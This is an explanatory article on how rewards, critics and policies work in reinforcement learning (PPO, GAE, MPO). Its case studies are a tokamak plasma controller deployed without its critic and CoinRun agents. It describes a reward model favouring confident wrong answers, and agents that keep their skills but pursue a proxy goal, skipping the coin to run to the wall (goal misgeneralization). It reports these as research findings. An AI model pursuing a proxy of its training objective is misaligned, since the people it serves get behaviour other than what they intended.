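# Critics used in training and absent at deployment: where the evaluation standard then resides

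## Rewards, critics and policies: what each does in training and what is deployed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving a numerical score to what it tries and changing it slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it for machine controllers, game-playing programs, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A system usually has more parts during training than when people later use it. One part chooses the actions or words. Other parts score those choices or predict their scores, and developers normally leave these scoring and predicting parts out of the finished product.

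The scoring applies an evaluation standard, the rule by which some outputs count as better than others during training. The rule may be as short as "the final answer matches the answer key", or it may be unwritten, such as what a group of paid annotators tended to prefer. When the scoring parts are removed, the standard may remain in some form inside the trained program, only its effects may remain, as a set of tendencies, or it may never have existed outside the training setup. Which of these is true of a given system depends heavily on what its parts did, and the parts are easy to confuse because several of them output a single number.

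### What each part does

The policy, or actor, is the network that selects an action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token.

The reward function is whatever assigns the score. It can be a formula, as in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, where Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The reward was the robot's forward speed plus 0.2 at every time step, minus small penalties for joint torque and hard impacts. It can also be a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct and turns the result into a reward. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) list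 exact-answer matching in mathematics, unit tests for code, and theorem proving as the usual kinds. Where nobody can write such a check, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human or AI preferences to score finished outputs. Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt with the better one labeled, and the model learns to give that one the higher score.

A reward model is an imperfect copy of the preferences behind it, and the policy is trained on the copy's scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) looked at the cases where their English reward model disagreed most with people. It gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to some that were confident and wrong. When a prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the annotators preferred a reply that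 asked for more details. The reward model gave a higher score to one that described kleicha as a porridge, so training on its scores pushes a policy towards the porridge answer.

The critic, or value function, is a network trained to predict how much reward will follow from a situation (some critics also take a proposed action as input). It does not set the evaluation standard. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the verifier returns 1, the reward is 1, and training corrects the critic. Besta and colleagues also distinguish the reward model from the critic, based on which weights are updated during training. The reward model stays frozen so that the training target doesn't change, while the critic needs retraining after every batch because it predicts the results of a policy that keeps changing.

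Suppose a situation offers one action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the critic's correct prediction for the situation is 0.5. If the policy later chooses the better action nine times in ten, the correct prediction rises to 0.9, even though the rewards have not changed. A critic's predictions therefore depend on both the rewards and the behavior of a particular policy, so even a perfect critic is not a copy of the reward function.

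### One step of PPO on a language model

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for robots and video games. PPO later became the main method for training chatbots on human feedback. In a typical setup, Zheng and colleagues hold four networks in memory at once: a policy, a reward model, a critic and a reference model. The policy and the reference model start as copies of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on examples to follow instructions. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model.

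In each training step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model gives each finished response one score, which the procedure attaches to the last token. The reference model, which is the model as it stood before reward training, computes a probability for each token, and the procedure deducts a penalty for drifting from those probabilities. Training raises the score minus this penalty, so the penalty is also part of the evaluation standard. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives an example in which the final token of a machine-written summary receives 4.50 from the reward model and all the other tokens receive only drift penalties.

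The critic reads the same response and predicts, at every token, the total reward still to come. Comparing that prediction with what happened gives the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected in that situation. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. To limit how far a single step can go, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one outside a band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. In Schulman and colleagues' 2017 experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the average was 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no limit. The second average was negative because of one task on which the unlimited version did far worse than random.

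Finally the procedure moves the critic's predictions towards the rewards that actually arrived, and the loop starts again with fresh responses.

| Part | Role in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; changes at every step | Deployed |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses; frozen | The policy runs without it |
| Verifier | Takes the reward model's place where a check exists | The policy runs without it |
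| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come; changes at every step | Discarded, except for any layers it shares with the policy |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the drift penalty; frozen | The policy runs without it |

The fourth row has exceptions. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trains a language model to make numerical estimates and designs the reward so that the critic's output tracks the size of the model's error. That critic can then serve as a confidence estimator, which is a reason to keep it after training. More often, it is convenient that the critic is temporary. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a network nobody will deploy can receive information the policy must not have, such as the reference answer to the problem.

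### Why a baseline leaves the expected update alone

The critic's prediction enters the advantage of every token. Whether the critic influences the policy on average depends on how its prediction enters that calculation.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that expected reward rises. For a single action it is

g = E[ (R − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes that action more likely, R is the reward that followed, and b(s) is the baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. The critic's prediction V(s) can be the baseline. So can the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, which is how some newer methods do without a critic.

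Now take the baseline's part of the expression by itself. Averaged over actions, it is

b(s) · Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so any increase in some of them is matched by an equal decrease in the rest. These changes sum to zero, and they still do when all of them are multiplied by the same number. Schulman and colleagues (2015) prove this for any baseline that depends only on what came before the action.

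A case with two actions shows it in numbers. Each action has a logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, and the two logits are equal, so each action has probability 0.5. The first action earns 1 and the second earns 0. When the policy takes the first action, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the first logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When it takes the second, the corresponding gradient is −0.5. The expected gradient on the first logit is therefore

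0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − b) + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (0 − b) = 0.25 − 0.25b + 0.25b = 0.25.

The baseline cancels out of the average, so the first action would gain at the same average rate whether the baseline were the correct prediction, 0.5, or a badly wrong one, such as 10. The baseline does change how widely the samples vary. With b = 0.5, every sample is exactly 0.25. With b = 0, the samples are 0.5 and 0. With b = 10, they are −4.5 and 5, which also average 0.25, but a learner would need a great many samples to detect that average. In this role, a good critic reduces the number of samples needed and has no other effect.

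The result holds even when the critic is given the answer. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that it is sufficient for the critic's extra information to be independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition, but the response's own eventual score does not. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model filled in Sudoku grids one cell at a time while the critic had access to the solved grid. This task gained the most from the extra information of those tested, and the solved grid could affect the policy only by making its updates less noisy. A critic can therefore be given the complete solution, and speed up learning considerably, without changing what the policy is learning to do.

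Two training runs with different baselines will follow different paths even if their expected updates are the same, because each run uses particular samples. *TPPO* (2026) examines what a bad critic does within a single response. Every token shares the same final reward, so differences in credit between tokens come only from the critic's predictions. If the critic's prediction rises between two points where the true expected reward falls, the advantages at those points are in the wrong order. These errors cancel over many samples, but each one makes the update noisier.

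The cancellation is also exact only for the plain gradient. PPO's limit on the probability ratio works differently for positive and negative advantages, and the baseline helps determine each advantage's sign. Many implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. Qi and colleagues object that this inflates leftover noise into a large training signal just when the policy has little left to learn. These distortions are minor, however, and do not make the critic a separate source of goals for the policy.

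### Bootstrapping, and what λ controls

Bootstrapping means using the critic's own prediction in place of rewards not yet observed. The procedure looks one step ahead, uses the critic to estimate how promising the new situation is, and treats that estimate as if it were the result, instead of waiting for the episode to end.

Go back to the two actions and suppose that their rewards arrive later, after an intermediate situation. The true outcomes are still 1 and 0. The critic, however, rates the situation after the good action at 0.2 and the one after the bad action at 0.6. With the critic's ratings standing in for the rewards, the expected gradient on the first logit becomes

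0.25 × (0.2 − b) − 0.25 × (0.6 − b) = −0.1.

The baseline cancels as before, but the update has the wrong sign, so the policy moves away from the action that earns more. Collecting more samples would not correct the direction. The policy has now picked up the critic's error. The error may not last, because the critic continues to learn from real rewards and its rating of the bad branch should fall. But the policy now visits the good branch less often, which slows the correction of that branch's rating.

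Practical systems mix observed and predicted rewards, and the usual recipe is generalized advantage estimation, from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the one-step surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the reward just received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one. The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. The advantage is then a fading sum of surprises:

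Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the first surprise counts, and the estimate relies entirely on the critic's prediction for the next situation. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed reward minus V(sₜ), which serves only as a baseline. An inaccurate critic introduces some bias at every λ below 1, while a perfectly accurate critic introduces none at any λ.

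In the two-action example, with γ = 1 and a single step between the choice and the reward, the expected gradient is 0.35λ − 0.1. It is −0.1 at λ = 0, crosses zero near λ = 0.29, and reaches the correct 0.25 at λ = 1. A value such as 0.95 gives nearly the correct gradient here, and is often safe for short episodes. On cart-pole balancing and two-legged walking, Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99, because the reduction in noise was worth the small bias. But a language model's response may be thousands of tokens long, and the weight on the final outcome shrinks with every token between the choice and that outcome. With λ = 0.99 and 500 tokens to go, less than 1 percent of the weight is left.

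For that reason, language-model training tends to use settings at or near the other end. A discount factor of 1 is common, and both *Back to Basics* (2024) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describe PPO for language models that way. Setting λ = 1 as well is a frequent default, for instance in the *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.ppo_advantage* module of ModelScope's training library. With γ = λ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. The critic is then only a baseline, and everything in the previous section applies to it.

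Two recent sets of experiments show what happens when developers move away from λ = 1. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so any sound training method should achieve a nearly perfect score. Using a variant of PPO with a different limit on step size, they found that training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. Part of the instability came from the critic predicting values outside the range 0 to 1, although the reward could only be 0 or 1. They also found that when the critic's training targets included its own earlier predictions, it fitted those targets almost perfectly while the policy's training remained unstable. Their remedy, following *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy, so that the critic learns from actual outcomes even when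 the policy's update bootstraps.

Bootstrapping lets PPO learn from less data by relying partly on the critic's estimates, but errors in those estimates can bias its updates. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias directly in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, they estimated the true policy gradient from about two million trajectories and compared it with the average direction of PPO's updates. Heavily bootstrapped PPO diverged further from the true direction as training went on, and lightly bootstrapped PPO diverged less. Larger batches reduce noise but do not remove this bias. In the team's mathematics runs, a method that replaced the critic with group averages overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO once each update used at least 1,024 trajectories, but it only matched the lightly bootstrapped versions. With small batches the critic was clearly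 useful, and the best PPO variant led by about two to three points.

### Policies trained directly towards the critic's score

Some methods train the policy directly to increase the critic's output. These methods mostly suit continuous actions, such as the voltage on a motor. The critic takes a situation and an action and predicts the reward to come. The training procedure then computes the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the critic's output, and adjusts the policy to move its action that way. Observed rewards train the critic and affect the policy only through it.

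If the true reward is highest when the action equals 2 but the critic has wrongly learned a peak at 3, a policy trained on the critic's slope settles at 3 and stays there until the critic improves. If the critic were only a baseline, the same mistake would mean some extra samples, but the policy would still move toward 2. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues discussed two methods that other researchers were developing at the time, both of which train a policy on the critic's slope. They had found the bias prohibitive at λ = 0 and expected similar trouble wherever a learned action-value replaced the return. They also acknowledged that the new methods worked when carefully tuned, on control problems with far fewer dimensions.

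A policy trained on a critic's slope is fitted to the critic, including its errors, so the critic's standard remains in the policy's behaviour after the critic is deleted. When a separate critic is used at λ = 1, the policy is instead fitted to the reward, and the critic's estimates have no systematic effect on the behaviour it learns.

### Separate critics and shared layers

That last statement holds only for a separate critic. There is another way to build one, in which the policy and the critic are a single network with two outputs. Most of the layers serve both. At the end the network splits into one small head that gives token probabilities and another, the value head, that gives the prediction. Schulman and colleagues provide for this case in the PPO paper. If the two share parameters, one combined objective has to train them both:

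policy objective − c₁ × (critic's squared error) + c₂ × (bonus for keeping choices varied)

The coefficient c₁ sets how strongly the critic's prediction errors change the shared layers. The original PPO robot experiments used separate policy and value networks, so c₁ was irrelevant. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes PPO for language models with one shared set of parameters and a value head on top.

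Large language models have long been trained with separate policy and critic networks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that separate networks reached clearly higher reward than a shared one but used more memory. Separation also allowed the critic to start as a copy of the reward model, a practice that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) traces to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. However, weights that judge a finished answer well can be poor at predicting how a half-written one will score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* notes that a critic copied from the reward model at first gives negative values at most tokens, because it still scores text the way the reward model did. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* identifies this starting point as a source of bias in long reasoning tasks and recommends training the critic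 on sample responses before the policy begins to learn.

Removing the critic can therefore mean two different things. If the critic was a separate network, deleting it removes every weight that was trained on prediction errors. If it was a value head, deleting it removes only the layer that turns the network's internal state into one number. Besta and colleagues count one parameter in that layer for each dimension of the state, which comes to a few thousand in a model of several billion. The shared layers, which were trained partly to predict reward, stay in the deployed model. Someone could attach a new head to test whether the prediction can still be read from them. A policy that never shared a layer with its critic might also contain such a prediction, because predicting outcomes may be useful for choosing well and the policy could develop that ability on its own. Researchers therefore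 have to measure the representations in both kinds of network to find out.

### Three senses of "internalised"

The common claim that a trained model has internalised its training standard can mean at least three different things, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

Conformity means that behaviour fits the standard. Testing it requires only outputs and a way to score them, and the result holds for the situations tested.

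Recoverability means that an outsider can extract the standard from the policy's probabilities, internal activations or weights. It comes in degrees, since someone may recover the ranking of two answers but not their scores, or scores on familiar material but not the rule that would extend them to new cases.

A policy uses the standard if it chooses by evaluating options against it. Evidence of this must be causal. Some part of the network must represent how good an option is, and changing that part must change the choice accordingly.

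The two-action policy shows the difference between conforming to a standard, carrying information about it and using it. After enough training the policy takes the first action 99 times in 100, so it conforms. An outsider who knows how training works can infer from its two logits that the first action scored higher, but cannot tell whether the rewards were 1 and 0 or 11 and 10, because adding a constant to both is equivalent to changing the baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. The policy does not use the standard, since it consists only of two numbers and a random draw. A different program might store the reward rule, score both actions by it and take the higher-scoring one 99 times in 100. It would behave identically, but it would be using the standard. A network might also contain a readable estimate of reward that has no effect on its behaviour, or it might consult a faulty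 copy of the standard and so fail to conform.

After training ends, the evaluation standard may be in the policy, in a form that an outsider can extract or that the policy uses. It may be lost, if the network that encoded it no longer exists and the policy retains the effects of its scores but not the rule that produced them. Or it may only ever have been outside the policy, like an answer key that the policy never read and that stays in the same file after training. More than one of these can be true of the same model. For example, a coding agent trained on both unit tests and a reward model for readable code might have a recoverable preference for readable code, while the tests remain in the engineers' repository.

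## A fusion-plasma controller whose critic stayed behind

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research. Its magnetic fields keep a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, away from the walls. The plasma's shape affects how stable it is and how well it keeps its heat, so physicists want to set the shape precisely and try new ones. Engineers usually calculate the currents for the magnetic coils in advance and add several separate feedback controllers. No sensor measures the shape directly, so another program estimates it from magnetic readings during the experiment.

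In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these parts with a single neural network on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne. A conventional controller still starts the plasma, then the network takes over all 19 control coils. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained the network in a simulator with a reward function and a critic, but installed only the policy on the machine.

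### What the designers scored

For each experiment, the designers specified target values over time. These included the plasma's current, 32 points on its boundary and, in some experiments, the position of an X-point, where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section falls to zero. At every time step, the reward function compared the simulated plasma with the targets, turned each error into a quality between 0 and 1, and combined the qualities into one number, giving extra weight to the worst. A second of perfect control earned a reward of 100, and breaking an operating limit ended the run with a large negative reward.

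A follow-up by the same groups, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describes how an error becomes a quality. The designer picks a "good" error that earns 1 and a "bad" error that earns 0.1, and between and beyond them the quality is

quality = 2 / (1 + 19^((error − good) / (bad − good))), with a ceiling of 1.

For the plasma's shape, the original settings were 0.5 and 5 centimetres, so any error below 0.5 centimetres received the maximum score, and an error of 2.75 centimetres received 0.37.

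Some parts of the standard had no target value. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage, TCV's power supply can stick at zero. The designers therefore added a term that penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when the current crossed zero.

The simulator computes the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and from them the plasma's shape. At the start of each run, the training procedure drew new values for uncertain properties such as the plasma's electrical resistance. It withheld these values from the networks, so a policy had to work across the whole range of them. Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days.

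### How MPO turns the critic's scores into a policy

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the learning algorithm, known as MPO. The TCV team used the simplified version from *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), published later that year. The critic takes a situation s and an action a and outputs Q(s, a), a prediction of the discounted reward to come. Training repeats three steps.

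In the first step, the critic learns from stored simulator data by bootstrapping.

The second step takes situations from the store, draws several actions in each from the current policy, and has the critic score them. Each action then receives a weight:

qᵢ = exp(Q(s, aᵢ)/η) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, aⱼ)/η)

The temperature η controls how strongly the weights favour the best-scoring action. The algorithm sets η automatically to keep the weights, on average, within a fixed distance of the policy's existing probabilities.

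The third step is ordinary supervised learning. It adjusts the policy to increase Σ qᵢ log π(aᵢ | s), which makes heavily weighted actions more probable, and a second limit restricts how far the policy can move.

Suppose a policy for one coil draws the voltages +10, 0 and −10, the critic scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, and η is 0.5. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A bell curve fitted to the weighted voltages is centred at about +5.8, so the policy shifts from 0 towards that value. If the critic wrongly swapped the first and last scores, the policy would shift towards −5.8.

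The policy therefore learns directly from the critic, as it does in methods that follow the critic's slope, although MPO needs only the scores of sampled actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the critic's possible errors as one reason for the limit in the third step. Adding 10 to all three scores in the example would leave the weights unchanged, so the policy learns which actions are better and by how much, but not how good the situation is.

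### A larger critic with a memory

TCV's control system runs 10,000 times a second and leaves the controller 50 microseconds per cycle. The policy was therefore a small feedforward network, which computes its output from only the current measurements and targets. The critic had no such time limit. It had 718,337 parameters, compared with the policy's 266,280, and included a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next.

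Degrave and colleagues tested whether the difference mattered by training a policy with a feedforward critic of 266,497 parameters, about the policy's size. The resulting policy was notably worse. Widening that critic to 926,209 parameters and then to 3,425,281 did not close the gap, so most of the benefit came from memory rather than size. A single set of readings leaves much of the system's state uncertain, because measurements and voltages arrive with delays and the plasma's resistance is hidden. A network with memory can use earlier readings to estimate some of what is missing.

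The deployed policy cannot do this calculation. Two different histories may end in identical readings and targets, and the critic can rate the same voltage differently in each, but the policy has to respond to both in the same way. It can therefore only learn from the critic a response that scores well on average across the histories that lead to those readings.

### The policy alone on the machine

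After training, the engineers compiled the policy and its table of targets into one program and removed calculations that the machine did not need. During training, the policy gave a mean and a standard deviation for each coil's voltage so that it could try variations. Abdolmaleki and colleagues designed the updates so that the shape of this distribution would hold some information about the critic's scores for nearby voltages. The compiled controller outputs only the mean and drops the standard deviation, which might have given an outsider some evidence of the evaluation standard. Without it, the controller has no action probabilities, which researchers use when they try to recover a reward from a language model.

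The team ran the controllers on TCV without adjusting any weights. For the basic manoeuvres, they considered errors within 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres a reasonable target. After each experiment, they measured the results with a separate program that reconstructs the plasma's boundary to an accuracy of about 1 centimetre.

| Experiment on TCV | Error in plasma current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
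|---|---|---|
| Basic manoeuvres: raising the current, stretching and moving the plasma | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tall, strongly unstable plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, a larger international tokamak, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity, a reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", with two X-points brought close together | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The figures are root-mean-square errors, which weight large deviations more heavily than small ones. The X-points in the snowflake experiment were harder to place, with an error of 3.7 centimetres. In another experiment, a controller kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full planned 200 milliseconds.

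These results are good evidence of conformity. They say much less about whether the controller contains the standard that produced them.

### Targets as inputs, scoring as habit

The deployed program includes the targets but not the function that scores deviations from them. The targets are stored as a table, and the policy receives the current entry together with 92 sensor readings. As Tracey and colleagues write, "the reward value is not computed during deployment." Much of the reward could not be computed directly then, because it was calculated from the simulator's full description of the plasma. The error sizes that count as good or bad, and the relative weights, are in the published training code.

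The original policy did not receive the deviations either. A conventional controller calculates an error, such as "the boundary is one centimetre too far out", and acts to reduce it. The TCV network receives raw magnetic readings and target coordinates, so any comparison between them must happen inside its layers. Degrave and colleagues call this "an internalized state reconstruction", which is a claim about the plasma's condition, not the reward. The network may well compute something that resembles an error, but accurate tracking cannot show whether it does. It outputs one voltage per coil in a single pass through its layers, without explicitly listing and scoring alternatives.

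Without an error signal, the policies tended to hold the plasma current slightly off target. A conventional controller adds up its past errors and corrects for a persistent one, which a network without memory cannot do. Tracey and colleagues calculated the average error in the plasma current outside the network and supplied it as an extra input, which reduced the bias considerably in simulation. The policy then received one deviation directly, but it still had no measure of how much that deviation mattered.

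Since the targets are inputs, an operator could in principle change them without altering the network. Degrave and colleagues expected that later versions could take new targets during an experiment. But they trained each policy on the targets of one experiment, so it might not respond well to others. They trained a new policy for each new configuration.

The deployed policy cannot adjust to a change in the scoring. If the physicists decide that the X-point's position matters more than the exact plasma current, they have to change the reward function and train again with the simulator and a critic, because no input of the policy represents that preference. They would also have to retrain if engineers replaced the power supplies that stick at zero. The policy learned to push its coil currents quickly through zero but does not represent the reason, so it would keep doing this with the new supplies.

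Tracey and colleagues tried several such changes in simulation. For a task in which the plasma only had to hold its shape, they lowered the good error from 0.5 to 0 centimetres and the bad error from 5 to 2.5. An error of half a centimetre, which used to earn full marks, now earned 0.71. The average shape error fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. The old policies had stopped improving at about the point where smaller errors no longer earned a higher score, as one would expect of policies shaped only by their scores.

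For the snowflake, the researchers trained an existing policy further with stricter scoring of the X-points. This reduced the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 centimetres, while the same amount of extra training with the old scoring reduced it to 0.54. Strict scoring from the start failed, with an error of 1.20 centimetres, because early attempts earned almost no reward and gave the learner little indication of how to improve. On the simpler task, the researchers also tightened the scoring gradually during training, but saw no clear benefit. They suspect that the critic, which had learned to predict the earlier rewards, could not adapt quickly enough when the scoring changed.

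### Critics with information the policy never receives

Besides a better memory, a critic can have inputs that the policy lacks, such as the solved grid in the Sudoku experiment or the exact state of a simulator. Researchers call this approach asymmetric actor-critic and the extra input privileged information. TCV's critic differed from the policy only in structure, but Degrave and colleagues mention privileged information as a possible extension.

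Privileged information can do harm if the critic receives it in place of what the policy has observed. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use a task in which an agent must choose between a road to heaven and a road to hell, and can first visit a priest to learn which is which. A critic that receives only the state of the world (where the agent stands and where heaven is) gives the fork in the road the same value whether or not the agent has been to the priest. The visit then earns no credit. Their remedy is to give the critic both the history h of observations and actions and the true state s. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, this critic's correct values equal those of an ordinary one:

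E[ V(h, s) | h ] = V(h)

The expected policy gradient is therefore unchanged. In both versions of the heaven-and-hell task, only the critic with both inputs trained a policy that succeeded.

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) extends the result from the full state to any signal that depends on the state, provided the critic also has the history. The signal could be the reading from a single extra sensor, or the action that an expert with full information would take. More information did not always help in the experiments. The critic with the full state struggled on one task whose state had many irrelevant features, and an ordinary critic did best on another.

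A privileged critic is expected to speed up learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) derives an upper limit on the error after a given amount of training, and shows that a privileged critic removes the part of that limit caused by different situations that look alike to the policy. The proof covers linear critics, so it is only suggestive for neural networks like those used on tokamaks.

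A privileged critic cannot teach the policy to make choices that depend on an input the policy lacks. Suppose that two hidden conditions are equally likely and produce identical sensor readings. Action A is worth 1 in the first condition and 0 in the second, action B is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and action C is worth 0.6 in both. The critic receives the condition, so it ranks A first in one and B first in the other, and never C. The policy cannot tell the conditions apart, so A and B are each worth 0.5 to it on average. C is therefore its best choice, and the unbiased gradient leads it there.

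The theorem concerns the policy gradient, which averages the critic's scores directly. MPO first passes them through an exponential, which can change which actions are favoured. If the policy samples A, B and C equally often and η is 0.2, the average weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, which favours the wrong actions, A and B. At η = 5 the weights are nearly equal and C is slightly ahead, as it should be. MPO's limits on each step tend to keep the weights even, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In principle the problem affects the TCV controller too, since the critic's memory could separate histories that the policy could not.

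### Later tokamak controllers

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, using a different algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and a privileged critic. The critic received the exact shape of the simulated plasma and noise-free signals, while the policy received only noisy sensor readings. Only the policy then ran on the machine, 4,000 times a second.

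Each of these controllers was trained for one fixed target shape, which the policy did not receive as an input. The target was therefore present only in the policy's learned behaviour, and a new shape required retraining, which took less than a day. In one early experiment with stronger heating than the reference case, the controller kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The training reward would have been lower for this error, but the deployed controller did not compute the reward. The team changed how the simulation handled plasma pressure and trained new controllers, which generally kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target.

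*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites reinforcement-learning controllers for several other tokamaks, including EAST and HL-3 in China. On DIII-D, the next step was to make the target changeable. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 120 shapes, switching the target at random every quarter of a second. The policy can follow new sequences of shapes without retraining, and in simulation its average error on a fixed shape it had not trained on was 2.01 centimetres. It also has an extra output that reconstructs the plasma's shape from the sensor readings. An outsider can therefore compare the reconstructed shape with the target, but only the reward function records how heavily training penalised the difference.

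## Game agents whose actor and critic learned different things

In a video game, researchers can keep the critic after training, change the game, and compare the critic's values with what the policy does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this with the platform game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy went somewhere other than where the critic's values were highest.

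### A coin that was always beside the wall

CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen, where a program generates large numbers of levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues built training levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall, and reaching it ended the episode. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

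The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what training rewarded. The reward function was correct throughout, but the policy mostly stopped conforming to it once the coin was no longer beside the wall.

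The agents did not ignore the coin completely. The researchers calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and the trained agents missed it less often.

### Where the critic's values peaked

Langosco and colleagues investigated what the critic had learned by collecting 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's average output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels most affected the critic's output. Those of the end wall affected it at least as much as those of the coin, although the coin may still have had some influence.

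This was reasonable as a prediction. The wall and the coin always appeared together in training, so the wall alone was enough to predict a nearby reward.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked at about time step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. If the policy had been steering the character toward the position with the highest value, the character should have stopped at the wall or returned to it after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

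The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and the policy moved right. Langosco and colleagues say the policy learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A proxy is a substitute goal that produces the same behaviour as the real goal during training, and it is non-robust if it stops doing so when the levels change. Being at the wall was the critic's proxy for getting the coin, and moving right was the policy's proxy for getting to the wall.

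### How far training pushed the policy towards the critic

That phrase suggests a chain in which the critic learns from the reward and the policy learns from the critic. The paper describes actor-critic methods in this way, with an actor that learns to optimise the critic's values. The description fits MPO, the tokamak algorithm, better than PPO, whose policy also learns from observed rewards, to a degree that depends on λ. Langosco and colleagues used λ = 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.999. Rearranging the formula for generalized advantage estimation separates the rewards from the predictions:

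Âₜ = Σₖ₌₀ (γλ)ᵏ rₜ₊ₖ + γ(1 − λ) Σₖ₌₁ (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹ V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

The r terms are observed rewards, the V(sₜ₊ₖ) terms are the critic's predictions for later situations, and V(sₜ) is the baseline. With these settings, γλ is about 0.949. If the coin is 10 steps away, its reward has a weight of 0.59, and the weights on the critic's later predictions add up to 0.40. If it is 35 steps away, roughly the distance from the start to the wall in the typical episode, these weights are 0.16 and 0.82. So early in a level, training pushed the policy mostly towards situations that the critic rated highly, while the reward itself had more influence close to the coin.

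The critic was therefore much more than a baseline in this experiment, but the policy could learn to agree with it only in situations that came up in training. Every training level had a solid end wall, so moving right and approaching the wall required the same actions. Episodes ended at the coin, so the policy never received an update for a move beyond the wall. Advantages teach a policy which actions to prefer in the situations it visits, without requiring it to store the critic's values as a rule for new ones.

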